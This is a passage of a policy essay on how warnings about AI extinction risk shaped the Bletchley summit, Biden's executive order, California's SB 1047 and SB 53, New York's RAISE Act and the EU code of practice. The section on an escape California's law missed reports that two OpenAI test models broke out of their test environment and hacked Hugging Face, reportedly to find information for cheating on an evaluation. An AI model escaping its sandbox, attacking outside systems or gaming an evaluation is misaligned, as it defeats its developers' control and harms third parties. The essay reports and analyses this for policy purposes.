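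Over the summer, "frontier" became the central term. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum in July and defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this definition, which shifts as models improve, "excludes the existing models from governance". In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The government's definition was slightly wider than the companies' because it also included models that match the most advanced existing ones.

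A week before the summit, Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime first, and loss of control last, which he described as possible "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted the May statement in full and told people that the risk was not something to lose sleep over.

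Rishi Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The warnings had helped to produce a summit, and perhaps an institute, but no binding rule, possibly because Sunak also wanted to attract the AI industry.

### What the summit left to others

The published scope was narrower than the June announcement. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the meeting would concentrate on the risks of misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and of loss of control over advanced systems. The document named "misinformation, bias and discrimination and the potential for mass automation" as wider risks. It said these could best be addressed by existing domestic processes and international ones, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe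 and the G7's Hiroshima process. About 100 people would attend.

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter's examples of harms "felt in the here and now": an algorithm that gets someone fired, a loan profile based on a postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. The signatories called the summit a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to write the rules.

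Its demands were as much about who took part as about what was discussed. The signatories wanted "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to AI. They argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones, which they did not ask the government to drop.

This episode meets more of the test for a neglected harm than most of the cases so far. The government plainly knew about bias. One of the background papers it published in October covered societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. There is also a written exclusion, but the stated reason was duplication, which does not depend on the image of extinction. The letter came two days before the summit opened, too late to change the programme, though civil-society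 groups had met the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, earlier in the autumn.

The duplication argument was reasonable for the international forums, which were working on these subjects, but much weaker for domestic policy. The main domestic process the government cited was the white paper, which gave regulators principles with no legal force. People worried about algorithmic sacking could expect no new protection, and neither could people worried about extinction.

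The summit did discuss some of the excluded harms. One of the four opening-day sessions on risks covered frontier AI's effects on society, including democracy and human rights. In its summary as chair, the UK government said participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", then mentioned "substantive discussion" of wider effects. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", without mentioning extinction, and said that fairness and bias also needed attention.

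On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk in London. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called this a fitting end to a summit that had given prominence to long-term risks, but judged that the summit had contributed substantively to international governance.

### Harris and the meaning of "existential"

Kamala Harris, the US vice president, used the summit to argue for a wider agenda. She spoke on its first day, but at the American embassy in London, and the White House published the speech as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She acknowledged the extreme risks, and Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) quoted her on cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

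Harris then spoke of other AI threats "currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential", according to Becker's *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*. Her examples, some of which RNZ (2023) reported, each had an identifiable victim, unlike human extinction. They were an elderly person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit fake photographs, and a young father jailed because of biased face recognition.

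This was clever rhetoric, and it relied on changing the meaning of "existential", because losing health cover can ruin a life without threatening the species. But the speech also shows that a politician could take the extinction warnings seriously and talk about discrimination to the same journalists on the same afternoon.

### Biden's order

Harris could point to a policy that did both, the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed safety and security, privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers among the order's subjects. The table compares the order's scope with the summit's.

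| Risk | Bletchley's scope | Biden's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and cyber attacks | Main focus | Safety-test reports from developers, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Loss of human control | Main focus | Included in the definition of the models the order worried about most |
| Discrimination | Left to other forums | Guidance on tenant screening, public benefits and hiring by federal contractors |
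| Fake content | Left to other forums | Guidance on labelling and detecting it |
| Loss of jobs | Left to other forums | Studies of the effect on workers, and principles for employers |

The difference in venue explains better than the image of extinction why the executive order addressed discrimination more fully than the summit did. Officials in Washington and London had read the same warnings, and companies lobbied in both capitals, so if the image by itself had pushed discrimination off agendas, it should have done so in the order too. But a president can instruct dozens of agencies at once, each with its own mandate, and the civil-rights agencies already had laws to apply. The organizers of a two-day meeting have to choose among topics. The order's provisions were not equally strong, however. Its reporting duty for developers was binding, and legislators later borrowed from it for statutes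 on catastrophic risk, whereas much of the material on discrimination was guidance.

Fiction may also have influenced the order. Biden had watched "Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One", in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine, one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff. Fortune quoted Reed as saying that if the president had not been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. Two days later, Fortune wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order.

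Reed's remark leaves open whether Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film, and the original report suggests that he was. It describes months of preparation, in which Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings and he questioned executives and campaigners at several more. In July, little more than a week after the film opened, the White House said it was already developing the order. A film about a murderous machine also cannot account for the order's guidance on tenant screening. At most, the story shows that Biden had a vivid example in mind while he finished a policy that others had been drafting for some time.

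### How much of the news was about extinction?

British headlines tended to single out extinction from Sunak's remarks. His October speech mentioned loss of control last and told people to sleep soundly. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) still led with extinction, and its full headline ended with "Sunak warns". LBC had done much the same in June with an article in which Sunak rejected scaremongering.

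Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold, centred more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. The extinction statement cannot have caused the rise, because their data stop at about the time it was published.

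Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted the harms in news from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks appeared most often, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, effects on people's thinking, existential risks and environmental risks. The press therefore wrote more about ordinary harms than about the end of humanity. But such counts give a front-page headline the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, and neither study measured what ministers read. Counts also cannot show whether extinction stories make readers care less about other harms, which researchers have tested with experiments.

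The critics of Bletchley also received press coverage. Connected by Data, one of the groups that organised the open letter, logged 49 news outlets, wire services and broadcasts that had carried it, including the BBC's evening news. An organiser's log is not a representative sample, but it shows that journalists had not excluded the critics. The government heard their complaint but did not change the summit's programme.

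### Chatbots, companies and funded experts

The release of ChatGPT explains the summit's timing better than the warnings do. Yudkowsky had been making his argument for about twenty years, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014. Neither led to a summit, so the image of extinction cannot have been sufficient to produce one. After November 2022 anyone could try a fluent chatbot, and the warnings concerned something that ministers and their children had used. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (May 2023) called raising the alarm about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era". Hinton also said that recent progress had changed his mind.

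The companies had unusually good access to the government. Their heads met the prime minister in May, while civil-society groups met the technology secretary. The June summit announcement quoted five executives and nobody from a union or a charity. The companies had also given the government privileged access to their models, which Sunak cited as a reason to put the new institute in Britain.

This access could explain why "frontier" risks displaced broader ones between June and October. A company that sells chatbots has reason to prefer a debate about future models to one about current products. But some executives had worried about dangerous AI long before they had anything to sell, and either sincere concern or self-interest would lead to the same behaviour here. There is no public record of a company asking ministers to leave bias out.

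Policy networks are the third candidate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given money to the Center for AI Safety. In the autumn of 2023, Politico reported that people connected with the same circle were advising the British government and working in congressional offices. Britain also had specialist institutes ready to help. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the white paper's sentence on existential risk and said it looked forward to advising on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, also sent in comments. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" among the developments since March.

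The networks are the most plausible explanation for why extinction appeared in British documents before it appeared in the headlines. When public alarm rose, officials already had a paragraph on extinction, some experts and a taskforce, while campaigners on hiring software had nothing as well placed in Downing Street. Yet the same funders were active in Washington, and the resulting order also covered discrimination. Ministers' wish for a summit that could produce an agreement may have mattered more. Sunak had invited China, and face surveillance would have been an awkward subject to raise with it. That this affected the agenda is a guess, since no official document gives it as a reason.

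### After Bletchley

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned the emphasis on existential risk in its report on large language models. It thought an existential catastrophe almost certain not to happen within three years and highly unlikely within ten. It called for more attention to the economic opportunity and to nearer-term risks such as cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and child abuse material, but it still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Most of the risks it named were forms of misuse, which Bletchley's scope had partly covered.

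The hosts of the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, kept Bletchley's subject but added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) said the discussions would focus on safety and the capabilities of the most advanced models.

France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, gave safety a much smaller place than it had at Bletchley, and used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment. The new US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase that unions and charities had used about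 Bletchley for the opposite reason.

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. According to the announcement, it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Sunak had expressly included bias in the institute's remit when he was quoting the extinction statement, and the government dropped it after ministers had stopped talking about extinction. If fear of extinction had kept bias off the British agenda, the opposite should have happened. The institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million research programme on keeping advanced AI under human direction.

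The warnings still drew public support. A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts. Yet India called the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "people, planet and progress". One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

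## How extinction risk was written into law

While the summits moved on to other subjects, legislators in California, New York and Brussels turned the warnings of 2023 into rules for frontier models. They could not regulate extinction directly, because no court would be left to punish it and nobody can measure how close a company has come to causing it. They wrote rules about smaller disasters instead, which the American drafters defined by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. All of them also set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule.

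### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the bill had an unusually direct link to the 2023 warnings.

According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill said a model had a "hazardous capability" if certain harms would be significantly harder to cause without the model. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes by itself.

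The final version of *SB 1047* called these "critical harms". It kept the $500 million figure but did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a threshold that had appeared in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, as Fortune (2024) reported when the state Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a yearly independent audit. The bill would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

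The bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that it focused on models capable of "extraordinary harms". Some critics objected to that focus. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose in Congress, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. She and seven other Californian members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

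Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous. He added that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting.

Lofgren and Newsom both used the missing harms as an argument against the bill instead of trying to add them. Newsom's office pointed out that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, so SB 1047 had not kept other AI harms off the legislature's agenda. A year later he signed a law that also applied only to very large models, which suggests this objection had not been decisive.

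### Fifty people in a single incident

After the veto, a working group convened by Newsom recommended transparency rules, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, based on its report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

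The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that harms from publicly accessible information don't count.

Under SB 53, the risk that someone will use a frontier model to make nerve gas and kill 60 people in a railway station is catastrophic. If 60 poisoners in different towns each got the same help from the same model and killed one person, the death toll would be the same, but no single incident would kill more than 50 people. This second risk therefore falls outside the definition, and the developer would not have to address it in the safety plan that the law requires. Deaths linked to companion chatbots would usually fall outside the definition for the same reason.

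Under an earlier version of SB 53, harm had to include more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to qualify, but these could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A gang that used a model to poison 120 people one at a time might have met that definition. The final version halved the number and dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct", which made it easier for one large event to qualify and harder for a series of small ones. Legislators do not seem to have explained the change in public. It fits the image of a sudden catastrophe, but it also makes the law easier for companies to comply with.

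SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the cost test. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on new models when they release them. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The law protects whistleblowers, but it does not require yearly audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

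### New York copies the definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its first version defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. The harm does not seem to have had to come from a single incident.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they replaced much of the text with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the new definition, which uses the same thresholds as SB 53 (50 people and $1 billion) and the same single-incident requirement. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's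 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

New York kept one stricter rule, which requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the independent audits included in earlier drafts.

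A common definition spares companies from following two sets of rules. It also means a single drafting decision in Sacramento now determines what counts as a catastrophe in both states.

### An escape that California's law missed

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Few real events have more closely resembled the image of a machine escaping its makers. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

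Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, developers generally have to report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, and nobody had been hurt. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments had limited reportable incidents to those involving actual harm.

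By contrast, the earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape, provided the models were large and expensive enough to be covered. The bill required reports of events that raised the risk of critical harm, including a "critical failure" of technical controls. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have accepted it.

The image of extinction probably didn't cause this gap, since a law shaped mainly by fear of rogue machines would very likely have covered an escape. Industry lobbying is a better explanation, because companies had an obvious interest in reporting fewer incidents. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for attempts to break into other people's systems (Constantin,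 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The EU code, draft by draft

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The act sets no minimum number of casualties. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and it can affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

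The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to meet these duties. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, was one of the three chairs of its safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Another was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

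The table compares the code with the American texts.

| | Harm covered | Figure | Training computation | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Reasonable care, shutdown, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | More than 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports |
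| RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours |
| EU code (2025) | Systemic risk | None | More than 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks to an acceptable level, report to the EU's AI Office before release |

The experts published successive drafts of the code, so readers can see when they downgraded a harm. The first draft, published in November 2024, included a taxonomy of systemic risks that interested groups could comment on, as Communia's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows. The taxonomy had six main types: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

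Under the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, companies would always have to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The draft moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies could choose to consider.

The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. In a letter to the Commission that month, the members called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to use a code of practice to narrow what legislators had agreed.

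The best legal defence of the change is that the AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination may not fit that definition, because a small, old program can reject black job applicants as easily as a frontier model can. The final chapter in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also states that it is relevant only to general-purpose models and "not AI systems", such as hiring software built on them. Other parts of the act cover those systems.

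But the definition names fundamental rights, and the Commission cited them as an example of systemic risk when it announced the code, according to ASIS International. The argument that other rules cover discrimination has also weakened since 2025, because the EU has postponed its rules for hiring systems.

The drafters made a partial concession in the final text of July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must still assess the same four risks in every case. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must also list other risks that their model might pose, drawing on categories that include fundamental rights. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, an option it does not have for biological weapons.

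Discrimination is the clearest case of a risk being excluded in the history of the extinction image. The drafters had put it on the required list, then took it off over written objections. The evidence that the image caused this change is weaker, because nobody seems to have argued that extinction mattered more, and manipulation stayed on the list although it is not mainly a threat to human survival.

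Companies could also press for a shorter list, because the Commission gave model providers their own workshops with the chairs. The choice of chairs may have mattered too. Bengio's role as a chair shows that the network behind the 2023 warnings took part in the drafting, but not that it got discrimination removed from the list.

### What 10^26 operations misses

Regulators like compute thresholds because developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. They use compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, which works only while more capable models need more compute.

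That link has weakened. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that he said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

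A model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under California or New York law. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not legally have to report on smaller models or incidents involving them. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), thought the largest Claude models had probably exceeded the threshold.

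Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, the incident fell outside SB 53 for two reasons, since it also injured nobody. McCandlish said better algorithms, and not just more computation, accounted for much of the recent progress. If such improvements cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would need about 3 × 10^25 two years later. It would then fall outside the American laws while being just as capable, though it would still be above the EU's threshold.

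Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that this would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the new threshold would be about a hundredth of the computation associated with leading models. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, show a smaller gap for most of Anthropic's models. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would also protect small companies.

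A lower threshold would only postpone the problem if algorithms keep improving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan sees both advantages and drawbacks in the idea. One drawback is that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

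The laws allow for some correction. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

### Losing control slowly

The casualty figures create a different gap, which affects existential risk itself. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

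Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. People lose trust in the news and in one another, companies and governments watch them more closely, and institutions get worse at responding to trouble. An attack on the power grid then sets off a collapse. On this view, the choice between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms is partly false, because some of the harms that Bletchley and the EU code treated as secondary could help cause the catastrophe.

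Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, governments and companies have less reason to listen to people. A state funded by taxes on automated companies, for example, could ignore striking workers without losing much revenue. This may happen even if each replacement is sensible by itself and no model disobeys anyone.

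Neither process would count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 while it was building up, because its harm would not come from a single incident. The final attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario might qualify, but earlier harms would already have caused most of the damage. The EU code comes closer to covering both processes because its wider categories include risks to society and democracy, but companies decide whether their models pose those risks.

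Both arguments are speculative, since voters might notice that they were losing power and act in time, or people might keep control by owning the machines. In any case, the laws would be hard to extend to slow risks. A duty on a developer works when one company's model causes a harm, but gradual disempowerment would result from the choices of thousands of employers and officials, none of whom a regulator could fine for it. The omission of slow risks therefore reflects the limits of product safety law as much as a lack of imagination, and nobody seems to have proposed that SB 53 cover them.

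### The case for narrow laws

Supporters of these laws reply that narrow rules can pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois, while Colorado's broader law on algorithmic discrimination never took effect.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way out of what it calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, but if they wait they may leave people exposed. A law that makes companies disclose how they manage risks gives later legislators evidence to use. Brookings made a similar case for starting with transparency.

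Numbers also make a law easier to enforce. An official can count deaths, add up damage and ask for a training record, whereas lawyers would argue for years over what "harm to society" means. A state with a narrow law can still address other harms through other rules. California's rules applying its job discrimination law to automated hiring systems took effect two days after Newsom signed SB 53.

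This is a good defence of limiting the law to a narrow subject, but a weaker defence of making every clause narrow. SB 53 could have required companies to report escapes without covering discrimination or democracy. The Hugging Face incident was the sort of evidence the law was supposed to produce, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Dario Amodei, whose company supported SB 53, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that transparency laws were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible.

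### Proposals to ban or slow frontier AI

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sought to go much further by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

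Their bill comes closer to the image of extinction than the state laws do, because it would ban dangerous machines before they cause casualties. But it is hard to decide which machines are dangerous. The magazine Reason warned in a headline that the ban would "criminalize today's AI", and it could well do so if Congress drew up a broad list of precursor traits. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

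That month, Amodei (2026) proposed a middle course in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He set out five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits" on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. One speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

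The speed limits would apply before any harm occurred, but Anthropic still relied on California's numbers elsewhere. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft that Politico had obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

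*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from rules its rivals could not afford to follow. By early December, Congress had passed neither the plan nor the ban.

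## Whether attention to one AI risk takes attention from others

Some critics thought the extinction warnings did damage well beyond any one summit or law. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called them a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. That October Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverted money and legislators' time.

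The claim that attention to one AI risk takes attention from others has several steps, and each needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines a version in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then distracts people from present harms. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract investors, that would not by itself make a regulator less interested in biased hiring software.

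### Do issues compete?

Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) set out the theory that attention is zero-sum, so any issue that joins the public agenda takes attention from another. An American network newscast of the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times for about eight. Poll respondents who could name as many important problems as they liked named four or five at most. Politicians often prefer to handle one problem at a time, and money spent on one programme can't be spent on another.

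Zhu turned this into a model of public concern:

change in concern about an issue = *b* × (its news coverage × concern about rival issues) − *c* × (rivals' news coverage × concern about it)

The first part is recruitment, in which news about an issue draws people who were worried about something else. The second part is defection, in which people who were worried about the issue turn to rival ones. The numbers *b* and *c* measure how strongly news coverage moves people in each direction.

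Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using polls and news reports from June 1990 to April 1991. News about the deficit drew public attention away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the effect on the economy. Zhu counted four of the six effects of one issue on another as competitive, though two of those were weak enough to be due to chance.

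A study covering a much longer period supports the zero-sum view more firmly. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Issues involving material values were more likely to compete, while those involving "postmaterialist" values, such as self-expression, were more likely to rise together. However, Gallup asks people for the country's most important problem, which makes issues more likely to appear to compete.

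Psychologists have asked the same question about worry. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people who become more anxious about one threat become less anxious about others. The opposing view is that worry about one threat makes people more worried about others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalisation. The pandemic was a chance to test this because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen.

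Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also used the pandemic as a natural experiment in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*. They found that worry about COVID-19 and climate change tended to go together. They concluded that people may have a limited pool of attention, but found little evidence of a limited pool of worry. If so, a minister could worry more about biased software after hearing about extinction and still spend less time on it.

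AI harms also differ from Zhu's issues because they belong to a single subject. A reporter assigned to cover extinction may end up writing about bias too, much as war reporters wrote about the economy. But aspects of one subject can also compete for attention. Jang and Park's *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* studied Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the South Korean ferry Sewol sank in 2014. As attention to the government's role in the disaster rose, attention to the ferry's owner fell, and vice versa. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether attention to extinction takes attention from bias.

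### What extinction headlines did to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

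Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be consistent across groups.

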